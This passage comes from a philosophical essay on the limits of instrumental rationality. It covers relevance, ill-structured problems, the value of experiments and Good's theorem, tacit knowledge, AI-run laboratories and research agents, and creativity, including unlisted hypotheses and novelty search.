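- Most problems that a living thing meets are not defined in this way, so it has to define a problem before it can solve it.
- No algorithm can do the defining. To mark out a search space, one must identify what is relevant, but that is another search, which needs a search space of its own, and so on without end.
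- Living things escape this regress because they build and maintain themselves, so that some things matter to them.

Trained networks are a problem for Jaeger's claim about formalising, because a program can acquire an ability through training that its makers can't define. Nobody has written down a definition of common sense, but AlphaGo Zero learned to play well without anyone writing down the maxims of good play. So even if four of the seven features resist definition, it doesn't follow that programs lack them.

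The premise about an algorithm's world is true of its symbols, but that doesn't make the world small in Savage's sense. A language model uses a fixed list of tokens, much as English uses twenty-six letters, but neither is a list of the problems one can write about. For Savage, a world is small if the agent can feasibly consider every act, state and outcome in advance. A program that talks to strangers can't do that any more than the café owner can, so it also meets problems that nobody has defined for it, and what Jaeger says about living things applies to it too.

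The regress resembles Ryle's, and it proves too much, because it would also rule out what bacteria do. A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison without first marking out a search space. Jaeger explains that it has evolved mechanisms for telling food from poison. If so, natural selection stopped the regress from outside by favouring bacteria that respond to the right chemicals, and training could do the same for a network.

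Jaeger would answer that nothing is relevant to an algorithm, because it isn't alive and doesn't need anything. This may be a good reason to deny that an algorithm has goals of its own. But a paralegal who doesn't care who wins a lawsuit can still find the letter that will decide it. One can pick out what is relevant to a goal without having that goal, and instrumental rationality concerns the means to given goals, whoever gave them.

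In an argument first published in 2023 and revised in 2024, Jaeger wrote that researchers had made very little progress on the four unformalised features in seventy years, and that he saw no realistic prospect of that changing soon. By 2026, people were giving a folder of documents and a question to coding agents, which are language models that can open files and run programs, and letting the agents decide which files mattered. His forecast has held up poorly for ill-defined situations and better for setting one's own goals, since these agents still start from somebody's request. He could reply that the agents only mimic the ability to handle ill-defined situations. But if no performance could count against that reply, it is a claim about what these systems are, and it gives us no reason to expect them to fail at any particular task.

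### The architect's commission

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) argues that machines need no new kind of process to handle vague problems. Simon lists what people have expected of a well-structured problem. It should have a definite test for solutions and a way to represent the start, the goal, every state in between, the possible moves and whatever the solver may learn. If the solver acts on the outside world, the representation should reflect the laws of nature exactly. All of this should take a practical amount of computation.

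Hardly any problem meets these conditions. Chess has a best move in principle, but a program can't calculate every possibility to find it, so it has to maximise an approximate score and search again when its opponent makes an unexpected move. Someone proving a theorem may borrow an idea from another proof that wasn't part of the problem as stated. Simon concludes that the problems we meet in the world are ill-structured, and that they become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

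Simon then describes an architect who has agreed to design a house. The client has mentioned the number of rooms and a budget, which the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2. There is no test for a good house, and no complete list of possible materials, which could include camel hides or ice. But the word "house" reminds the architect of a floor plan and a structure. "Structure" reminds him of support, roofing and utilities, and "utilities" of heating. Once he reaches the heating, he knows how fast the walls lose heat and that the rooms must stay at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, so the rest is a calculation. Simon says that such a problem is well structured in the small and ill structured in the large.

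The design needs a problem solver and a memory. The solver works on the current subproblem, while the memory recognises familiar features in it and supplies further goals, constraints and alternatives. Simon compares this with how the British navy designed a battleship. The admirals specified the speed and armour they wanted, and the constructors then consulted about fourteen specialist departments, including those for engines, guns and torpedoes. Each department had a fairly definite task, and the navy's "memory" was its knowledge of whom to ask next.

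With this way of working, a later decision can undo an earlier one without anybody noticing. The order of the steps also affects the result, so an architect who starts with the façade will design a different house from one who starts with the rooms. The café owner may have gone through similar steps. Worry about the summer made her think of extra seats, then of putting them on the pavement, which required a permit. By the time she could compare a letter with a visit, she had already made most of her decisions.

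Simon considers the objection that all the real work of solving a problem is in structuring it. He and Allen Newell had replied that, if this were so, people would have trouble with only the first of several similar tasks, since they could reuse the structure. This is a good answer for puzzles but a weaker one for an architect whose next client wants something quite different, and Simon grants that people spend much of their effort on structuring.

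Simon's account does stop Jaeger's regress. The architect never searches through everything he knows for what is relevant, because "heating" brings insulation to mind directly. But the account still has to explain why "heating" reminds him of insulation and not of his grandmother's stove. Simon suggests a large set of rules, each of which brings up an item when a certain feature is present. In 1973 a programmer would have had to write them all, and Dreyfus attacked programs of that kind. A network can now learn such associations through training. Either way, recognising that insulation matters is not reasoning from goals to means. On Simon's own account, the architect uses means-end reasoning within each subproblem, but a different process determines which subproblem he works on.

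### A method for finding what matters

Computer scientists have since tried to build relevance into a system's design using relevance realization, a theory that John Vervaeke and other cognitive scientists proposed in 2012. According to the theory, what is relevant depends on the task, and people discover it by going back and forth between what they have learned and what they are looking at. Jaeger and Vervaeke have argued that this process is not computational. In *Realize What Matters* (September 2026), Theologitis, Light and colleagues nevertheless used the theory to design R3Con, a method by which language models answer questions about large collections of documents.

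R3Con first has a model summarise what each document contributes to the question. The model then summarises each document again, with access to the first summaries of all the others. Next it chooses a structure for the information, such as a table or a graph, and fills it in. Finally it writes code to explore the result and answers the question.

Theologitis and colleagues illustrate the second reading with Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. They asked how many people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper report of an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel seems irrelevant until one reads the captain's log, in which he says he plans to tie his hands to the wheel. The log shows that the corpse is another victim. Theologitis and colleagues compared R3Con with nine other methods, and only R3Con found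 all 13 victims.

They also ran two larger tests, CorpusQA and Loong, with another language model marking the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.6 | 37.4 |
| R3Con without the relevance summaries | 52.6 | 24.0 |
| R3Con without the chosen structure | 63.2 | 33.0 |
| Best rival method on each test | 50.8 | 29.0 |

Removing the summaries hurt the results most, so the theory seems to have identified something useful. But the method's lead over its best rival ranged from 27 points on financial documents in CorpusQA to 0.03 points on legal cases in Loong. Even with the full method, the model got most of the Loong questions wrong.

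On CorpusQA, they also gave the documents to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without any special method. Using a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5, it scored 70 per cent against R3Con's 71, but cost $1,625 to run against R3Con's $439. A general agent can evidently work out what is relevant about as well without the theory built in, though at a higher price. Both results count against the view that algorithms can't work out what is relevant. R3Con's model even created a modest new representation of what it had read when it sorted Dracula's victims into those on the voyage and those in England. But people had chosen the question and the documents, so neither system had to decide what was worth asking.

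### Ends that start out vague

Simon's client wanted a house without knowing exactly what kind, so part of the architect's job was to help the client decide. Pirolli (1992), in *Knowledge and Processes in Design*, counts finding, refining and reformulating goals among the processes that design always involves. Getting the café owner's permit is a simple goal by comparison, because the official either signs it or doesn't. But suppose she began by wanting a livelier café.

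Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what promotes our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. In 1962 the philosopher Aurel Kolnai argued against Aristotle that we deliberate about ends. For Kolnai, someone whose end is fixed faces only a technical question about how to reach it, and she deliberates in the full sense when she has to weigh one end against another. In the 1970s David Wiggins read Aristotle more generously, arguing that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" also covers what would count as achieving an end. Someone with a vague wish has to find the best specification of it before she can look for means.

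Suppose eight small tables on the pavement would bring the owner thirty more customers a day, most of whom would leave within ten minutes. One long table would bring only five more, but they would stay for an hour and talk to each other. She should buy the small tables if "livelier" means busier, and the long one if it means more conversation. She can calculate which option is better only after she has decided what she means by "livelier", so she can't use that calculation to decide.

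A defender of instrumental rationality might say that someone choosing a café already prefers one kind and just doesn't know which. The state space can then include her uncertainty about her own tastes as well as about the weather. She might spend a morning in a crowded café, hate it, and so learn what she wanted all along. This describes some cases well, but in others her wish isn't definite enough to be discovered, and she makes it definite by choosing.

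The defender could also tell her to choose the meaning of "livelier" that best serves her other goals. If she needs thirty more customers to pay the rent, this gives her an answer. But some of her other goals may be as vague. She also wants to be a good neighbour, and may decide what that involves and what "livelier" means by adjusting each to fit the other.

Another option is to use the word "means" more broadly. Conversation at the long table would be part of the café's liveliness rather than a cause of it, and many philosophers count a part of an end as a means to it. In this broad sense, specifying an end is means-end reasoning. But means-end coherence then helps her very little, because hardly anything is necessary to an end that is still vague.

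Reduction as standard has trouble here too, because the owner's goal isn't definite until she has used the skill. Asking her a year later whether she is glad she bought the long table may not settle whether she chose well, since a year of listening to the conversation may have changed what she likes. Still, she can specify her goal well or badly. If she took "a livelier café" to mean one with recorded chatter playing to empty chairs, she would be making a mistake, and she could see that before choosing between the tables.

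## Experiment

Spending a morning in a crowded café to find out whether one likes it is a small experiment, and so is breaking an egg into a saucer to check whether it has gone bad. One can use decision theory to work out what such a test is worth before running it, so experiment has a fuller formal theory than communication, charisma or creativity.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the café owner could bake her own bread by a new process. If it works, she gains 100 units of utility over the year, and if it fails, she loses 50. She thinks it will work with probability 0.4. Adopting it at once has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, and staying with her present supplier has an expected utility of 0. Given what she knows now, she should adopt it.

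A perfect test would let her adopt the process only if it works. She would gain 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise gain nothing, so her expected gain would be 40. Without the test, the best she can expect is 10. The test is therefore worth 30, and she should buy it at any price below that. The value of information is this difference between the best she can expect with the information and without it.

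Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a trial batch gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the process works.

| Process | Trial batch | Probability | Value if she adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Good | 0.32 | 100 |
| Works | Bad | 0.08 | 100 |
| Fails | Good | 0.12 | −50 |
| Fails | Bad | 0.48 | −50 |

If she adopts after a good batch, the two "good" rows contribute 32 − 6 = 26. Adopting after a bad batch would contribute 8 − 24 = −16, so she stays with her supplier and gets 0. The plan is therefore worth 26. Adopting without a test would be worth 26 − 16 = 10, so the test adds 16, even though it will lead her to the wrong decision one time in five.

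If the test is right only 55 per cent of the time, adopting after a bad batch would contribute 18 − 16.5 = 1.5. Since this is positive, she would adopt whatever the batch was like, and the test would have no value. In this example, a test has value only if it is right more than 57 per cent of the time, because a less accurate one would not change her decision.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given that fact and many others. Ayer asked why we should bet on the second figure if both are correct relative to their evidence. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out Good's proof and finds earlier versions of the idea in an unpublished note by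 Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's book.

Let H(i) be the hypotheses, E(k) the possible results of the test, and u(i, j) the utility of act *j* if H(i) is true. The theorem is that

Σ over k max over j Σ over i P(H(i)) P(E(k) | H(i)) u(i, j) ≥ max over j Σ over k Σ over i P(H(i)) P(E(k) | H(i)) u(i, j)

On the left she picks the best act after seeing the result, while on the right she commits to one act in advance. She can't do worse on the left, because after seeing the result she can still choose the act she would have committed to. The two sides are equal only when one act is best after every result, as with the 55 per cent test.

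The proof assumes that she has a definite probability for each hypothesis, revises it by the rules of probability when the result comes in, and then chooses whatever maximises expected utility. It also assumes that looking changes nothing except her beliefs. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. If she read a plot summary before choosing, she would know the villain and want the biography instead, so she is better off not reading it. In another case, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks you will pick if you know nothing. You can expect the dollar if you pick without information, but only 90 cents if you follow a tip that is right nine times in ten.

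Experiments on people often break this last condition. When the café owner phones the permit office to ask what happened to other applications, the call itself may put the official in a worse mood. She can include that risk in her calculation, but then collecting the evidence has a downside, and the theorem doesn't imply that she should collect it.

The theorem holds without some of its other conditions. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends it to someone who learns things without becoming certain of them, like a baker who thinks the crust looked right but saw it in poor light. The requirement of definite probabilities matters more. People trying something new usually have imprecise beliefs, like an owner who will only put the chance of success somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2015) shows that the theorem fails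 for such people on plausible decision rules.

### Exploring and exploiting

Often the only way to find out about an option is to take it. Suppose a baker's usual loaf earns 10 a day. A new loaf would earn either 16 or 2 a day, with equal chances, and one day's sales would show which. The new loaf earns 9 on average, so on her last day in business she should bake the usual one. With two days left, she should try the new loaf first. She earns an average of 9 on the first day, then bakes whichever loaf earns more, for an average of 13 on the second. The total is 22, compared with 20 for baking the usual loaf on both days. With ten days left, the totals are 126 and 100.

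This is the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. By exploring, she gives up 1 unit on the first day and gains 3 on each later day, so it is worthwhile only if she has time to use what she learns. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins solved the case where the options are independent and future earnings are discounted at a constant rate. His solution is to calculate a score for each option separately and always choose the option with the highest score. The score includes the value of finding out how good an option is, so a loaf she has hardly tried can outrank one with better average sales. The solution no longer holds if she can learn about one loaf from another's sales, as she probably could in a bakery.

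### What the calculation starts from

The owner began with two hypotheses, one test, a figure of 80 per cent and an oven. The theory provides none of these.

The process might work in winter and fail in summer, and if that never occurs to her she will not test for it. (Where new hypotheses come from is a question about creativity.) She also has to think of the possible tests herself. She could have asked a baker in the next town who tried the process last year, which would cost one bus fare. The 80 per cent has to come from experience with similar trials, and there is none for a new kind of trial. It also depends on who does the baking. If the baker is clumsy, the same trial might be right only 55 per cent of the time, and its value would fall from 16 to nothing. So the calculation takes as given a figure that already reflects her skill as an experimenter, just as the 0.35 reflected her skill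 as a talker.

Designers of automated laboratories divide the work in the same way. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), language models turn a research goal into hypotheses, protocols and code before anyone has formalised the space of possible designs, and numerical methods then choose designs within that space.

The sociologist Harry Collins did the best-known study of apparatus in 1971, for his master's dissertation (recalled in Fetz and Collins, 2018). He looked at how physicists learned to build a new device called the TEA laser. He tells Physics Today's *Q&A* that the journals contained very good information about it. Yet physicists who worked only from articles built things that looked like lasers but didn't work. Everyone who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory that already had a working laser. Collins also found that it didn't help to talk to a go-between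 who had never built one.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) reports that Western laboratories had only just repeated Russian measurements of sapphire made twenty years earlier. Collins attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge, Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot tell. These cases don't prove that nobody could have written the knowledge down. Some of it may have been a fact about a wire or a gap that no author knew was important, and a better article might have included it. But a physicist choosing between experiments in 1971 would have been wrong to think she had much chance of building a working laser from the article, however well she reasoned about what the laser would show.

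The philosopher Ian Hacking had a more basic objection to treating experiment as a way of choosing between hypotheses. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983) he argued that much experimental work does not test a theory. Experimenters spend their time trying to make an effect appear and keep it stable enough to study, and mostly they fail. The lecture slides *Tacit knowledge* quote his list of what goes wrong, which includes reactions that don't happen and numbers that need cooking. One of his examples of discovery is the astronomer William Herschel, who noticed while looking at the sun through coloured filters that some let through more heat than others. This led him towards the discovery of infrared radiation, though he hadn't been testing any hypothesis about it.

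A defender of the theory can add a state called "something interesting turns up" and give it a probability. That might justify an afternoon of playing with filters, but Herschel could not have worked out from it that he should pay attention to the warmth and ignore the colour.

### Whether thought can replace trials

Experiments take time as well as skill and apparatus. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly argues against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems just by thinking about them. He criticizes a scenario in which a new AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders some by email, and two days later has the beginnings of a nanotechnology industry. Kelly replies that no amount of thought about existing papers will reveal how cells age. That requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years, and "thinking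 about the potential data will not yield the correct data". A simulation would run faster, but somebody would have to check it against real cells, which develop at their own speed.

The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* restates the charge and lists experience and creativity alongside data as things intelligence doesn't replace. Data and experience take time to collect however intelligence is defined, but creativity belongs on the list only if intelligence is defined to exclude it.

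Kelly is right that better thinking can speed up a project only up to a point. If a project takes 100 weeks, 60 of them spent waiting for trials, even instant thought can't shorten it to less than 60. The usual reply is that better thinking also reduces the number of trials. Suppose one of a baker's sixteen sacks of flour is ruining the dough, and each trial dough takes a week. Testing the sacks one at a time could take fifteen weeks. If she tests a mixture of flour from eight sacks, she learns which half contains the bad one, and by halving the remaining sacks each week she finds it in four weeks. With enough bowls, she could test every sack at once and finish in one week. She can't finish sooner, because however well she thinks, she needs at least one round of trials to identify the sack.

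Research with language models gives the reply some support. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes a system that proposes several hypotheses and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most, instead of the one that would most improve its predictions overall. On three benchmarks, it recovered the underlying mechanism more often than earlier methods and with fewer experiments, though its success depended on how good the model's hypotheses were. In one case from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), researchers treated immune cells with a compound that both starves them of energy and stops them from attaching sugars to their proteins. GPT-5 Pro suggested adding mannose, a sugar that restores the second process, to see which of the two disruptions caused the effect. The researchers think controls like this saved them many months, but they had no comparison group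 working without the model.

Automation can also speed up the trials. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. The paper on the project, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 40 per cent lower cost per gram of protein than the best earlier result and a 27 per cent higher yield per litre. According to R&D World, the project took 36,000 experiments over six months to make one standard test protein more cheaply. These are the companies' own results, and a comparison with the earlier record doesn't show how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices and how much from the number of trials. Kelly could cite the project in support of his argument, since the system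 needed six months of laboratory experiments to improve the production of one protein.

People also need to check claims about automatic laboratories. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the scientists behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new inorganic materials, published a correction in January 2026 revising their claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked.

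Kelly goes too far in telling his readers to relax. The time that thinking can save depends on how long the trials take, and for a computer program a trial may take a second.

### Advice at the bench

Collins's physicists could not learn from articles, but a language model can answer questions, look at a photograph of a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading language models of the time. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no teacher. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used a model.

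The trial mainly measured whether people completed a sequence of three laboratory tasks, which four of the 77 with a language model did and five of the 76 without. So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. Growing cells was the only one of the three tasks that many people managed. On it, 69 per cent succeeded with a model and 55 per cent without, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model multiplies the chance of success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

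Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits Collins's view that people pick up laboratory skill by watching it done. But other results fit his view less well. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half the novices learned it without a mentor or a language model. In another task, the obstacle was often wrong technical details from the models rather than a lack of manual skill.

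### Machines that choose their own experiments

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) put 13 language models in simulated worlds, where experiments involved no physical work, and asked them to find the direct causes of an outcome. The models had a budget for observations and experiments, and the variables had meaningless names so that nothing the models had read about the world would help.

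It is hard to tell direct causes from indirect ones. For example, turning up an oven may make dough rise faster only because it warms the kitchen. To find out whether the oven has a direct effect, one has to change its temperature while holding the kitchen's fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 worlds when it received data from experiments controlled in this way, and in 9 when the experiments let the other variables change. When it chose its own experiments, it hardly ever held the other variables fixed. A budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17 to 78 per cent, mostly because it could test more candidates in the same uncontrolled way.

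Liu and colleagues trace 94.5 per cent of all the models' errors to designing experiments rather than drawing conclusions from them. The figure is less striking than it looks, because a model that never tests a candidate has no evidence to misread, so its mistake always counts as one of design. The drop from 14 to 9 suggests that the models also have trouble interpreting misleading evidence.

In these worlds, a textbook routine found the right causes in 299 of 300 runs at the normal budget. The routine screens the variables, runs one controlled experiment on each candidate and applies a standard statistical test. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without prompting and was right in all 15 of its worlds. Three other models never ran any until Liu and colleagues gave them a written five-step procedure. They then ran between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per world and scored 87, 73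 and 40 per cent. The procedure helped them more than maxims helped Ryle's stupid chess player, but their scores still differed widely under the same instructions.

The simulated worlds are small in Savage's sense, because every variable and every permitted experiment is on a list. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a large world. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, received the central question of one of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model time and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

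The agents did all the programming without help, and their first hypotheses resembled those the human researchers had started with. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea and gave up ideas too easily, so it ended with its weakest. One had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on a method after five. When other AI systems reviewed the work and found serious faults, the agents added caveats and carried on.

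By the owner's arithmetic, both agents made two mistakes. A test on a handful of invented examples is like the trial batch that is right 55 per cent of the time, so its result shouldn't have changed what they did. They could also have run better tests at almost no cost, because both finished with more than half their model budget unspent and had no other use for the money.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that a machine had written the work. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on one of the questions in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, so nobody can tell from these two studies whether a model that experiments perfectly in a small world would also do better in a large one.

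### Which reductions hold

Reduction as standard works well for experiments. We can judge a test by how much it improves the experimenter's later choices, averaged over its possible results, so a careful trial that finds nothing may still have been worth running. The same standard covers curiosity if knowledge is among the experimenter's goals. Herschel's afternoon with the filters is harder to judge this way, because nobody could have estimated its value beforehand, and we call it a good experiment mainly because of what he found.

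Reduction as description holds for choices among listed tests, and Good's theorem makes it falsifiable. If someone turns down free evidence that could change her decision, and has no separate reason to avoid it, such as preserving suspense or not annoying an official, then she is not maximising any utilities over the outcomes of that decision. To describe Kirgis's agents as maximisers, we would have to suppose that they valued finishing early, although their instructions encouraged them to use the remaining budget.

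Instrumental reasoning is the mechanism behind only part of experimental skill. Working out that one can halve the sacks and deciding to hold the kitchen's temperature fixed are both reasoning from a goal to a means. Getting a laser to work after copying the diagram correctly isn't reasoning of this kind, and neither is noticing that one filter feels warmer than another.

Reduction as production remains open, because none of these studies trained a system to experiment. It looks likely to hold in worlds like those of Liu and colleagues, since a program can score every attempt and GPT-6 Astra already gets these worlds right, however it was trained. For research questions like those of Kirgis and colleagues, experts would have to spend days reading each attempt to determine the reward, and nobody could arrange that for a hundred thousand attempts.

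## Creativity

The baker who tested sixteen sacks of flour had already assumed that one of them was ruining her dough. If the salt was the problem, she could not have found that out by halving the group of sacks, however cleverly, and would have had to think of a cause other than the flour.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and counts jokes, sculptures and jet engines as ideas along with theories. An idea may be new in history or new only to the person who has it. Boden thinks we mainly need to explain the second kind, since any idea new in history was also new to the person who thought of it. A shop owner who thinks of a joint permit application is therefore creative even if shops in another town did the same years ago.

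Boden distinguishes three ways of producing such ideas. One is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Another is to explore a conceptual space, an accepted style of thinking with its own rules, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 in a game played by the Go program AlphaGo. The move startled expert players but broke no rule of Go. The third way is to transform the space by changing one of its rules. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé suggested that benzene was a ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry.

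The line between exploring and transforming isn't sharp. Even a trivial change of rule makes something possible that wasn't before, so one has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

In 2009 Boden thought combination was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. A program can pair concepts indefinitely, but most of the pairs are worthless, and picking the good ones takes a great deal of ordinary knowledge. To understand Macbeth's description of sleep as knitting up a ravelled sleeve, a reader has to know that people knit to mend clothes as well as to make them. The joke program JAPE generated "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer", but only after its programmer had added sounds and spellings to a network of over 30,000 units.

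Language models have since absorbed much of that knowledge from text. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) therefore proposed a different limit, arguing that models trained to reproduce a given distribution of text might combine and explore but could not transform. This doesn't follow from how they are trained, because a combination of familiar ideas can sometimes break a rule. Kekulé, for example, already had the ideas of a string and a ring.

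### Hypotheses nobody has listed

In decision theory, people learn by Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how likely it made the evidence, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose that for a month the baker's bread fails on Tuesdays and Fridays but no other days, and she has three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of this pattern | Probability after |
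|---|---|---|---|
| Old yeast | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Cold kitchen | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Bad flour | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

None of the three hypotheses explains the pattern well, but she ends up half convinced that the kitchen is too cold, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses she has listed. Then she remembers that her assistant works on Tuesdays and Fridays and measures the salt with a bigger spoon. If the extra salt is the cause, the pattern had a probability of, say, 0.5. She could not have reached this hypothesis by updating, because it was not on her list and had no probability to update. Even if she had listed it with probability zero, updating would have left it at zero.

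The products of the two middle columns add up to 0.024, so the pattern was improbable under every hypothesis she had thought of. That was a warning, but improbable things happen all the time. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a chance of about one in a million, and nobody concludes from one that the coin is strange. A low probability is suspicious only if some other hypothesis would make the pattern more likely, and she hasn't thought of one yet.

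In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "something I haven't thought of". Suppose the baker gives it 10 per cent and scales down her other hypotheses. To update, she needs the chance of seeing the pattern if something else is wrong. If she puts that chance at 2 per cent, the probability of the catch-all falls to about 8 per cent, but if she puts it at 50 per cent, the probability rises to about 70 per cent. She has no basis for either estimate, because the chance depends on what the something else is. Even if the catch-all reached 70 per cent, she would learn only that she should go on looking.

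The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø dealt with the moment when the new possibility arrives. Under their rule, which they call *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the old hypotheses give up probability in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same:

P_new(h) ÷ P_new(h′) = P_old(h) ÷ P_old(h′)

If the baker gives the salt a probability of 0.4, the probabilities of the yeast, kitchen and flour drop to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.05. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choice. Roughly, thinking of the salt shouldn't change how she would bet between the yeast and the kitchen. The rule keeps her consistent, but it doesn't determine how much probability the salt should get.

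The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their cases, your partner says she is working late, but you see her go into your best friend's house that evening and conclude that the two are having an affair. Somebody then points out that they may be planning your surprise party. This possibility, which had never occurred to you, makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though you had considered both from the start. A defender of the rule can reply that the ratios from before that evening were fine and that you misread the evidence because you didn't see how innocent friends could behave like this. That is plausible here, but it means reassessing old evidence whenever you think of a new possibility, and the rule doesn't specify when to do so.

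In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson ask how people can plan for possibilities they can't name. People can't choose to be aware of something, but they do learn in which situations they tend to overlook things. A baker in her first month with a new oven has good reason to expect surprises, so she shouldn't sign a year's contract to supply a hotel. This is sound instrumental reasoning, and a cautious person with no ideas could follow it. It leaves open how much probability to reserve for outcomes one can't describe, and what value to put on them.

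### Listing everything from the start

Perhaps only reasoners who start with a short list of hypotheses have this problem. Solomonoff induction starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, so a baker who used it would have salt on her list from the start, and no idea could ever be new to her.

This is true of an ideal reasoner, but such a reasoner would not need creativity. It would also know every mathematical proof as soon as it knew the axioms. For any other reasoner, the difficulty is finding the good hypothesis in the list. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs all programs in parallel, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If some program produces a checkable solution, the procedure will eventually find it. But if that program is 40 bits long and takes one second to run, the search could take about 2^40 seconds, or 35,000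 years.

A machine can list every idea without being creative. A creative baker thinks of promising ideas early, so salt is among the first ten things she considers rather than somewhere after the trillionth. Bayes' rule doesn't provide this order, and Solomonoff's weights only favor short programs, which helps little in baking.

### When aiming at the goal gets in the way

A searcher can't always reach her goal by trying next whatever seems to bring her closer. A Chinese finger trap, for example, tightens when you pull your fingers apart, and to get free you have to push them together, which looks like the wrong direction. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls a problem deceptive when following the measure of progress leads a search away from the solution.

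They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their program tries out many networks, lets those with the highest scores reproduce with random changes, and repeats this up to 250,000 times. Normally a robot scores higher the closer it stops to the exit, measured in a straight line. In novelty search the exit plays no part in the score, and a robot scores higher the farther it stops from where other robots have stopped:

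ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ over i dist(x, μ(i))

Here *x* is the robot's final position, μ(1) to μ(k) are the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, and dist is the squared distance between two positions. A robot scores 4 if all its neighbours stopped 2 units away, and 100 if they all stopped 10 units away. An archive of earlier robots that were novel when they appeared discourages the search from returning to the same positions. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also assigned scores at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

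| Maze | Closeness to exit | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit. Selecting robots for their closeness to the exit does no better than chance in this maze, because they crowd into the dead ends and the way out leads through places with much lower scores. Novelty search also fills the dead ends, but once robots have stopped there, it no longer rewards others for doing the same. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 when selecting for closeness. In a separate task with a two-legged walker, it produced controllers that walked farther than those selected for distance.

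A defender of instrumental rationality has two good replies. The first is that the robots were rewarded for reducing their straight-line distance to the exit, which is a poor substitute for the goal of reaching it. That is true, but rewarding only arrival at the exit would give the program no basis for choosing among the robots until one got there by luck. Measuring distance along the corridors would work, but it requires a map of the maze, and anyone with the map has already solved the problem.

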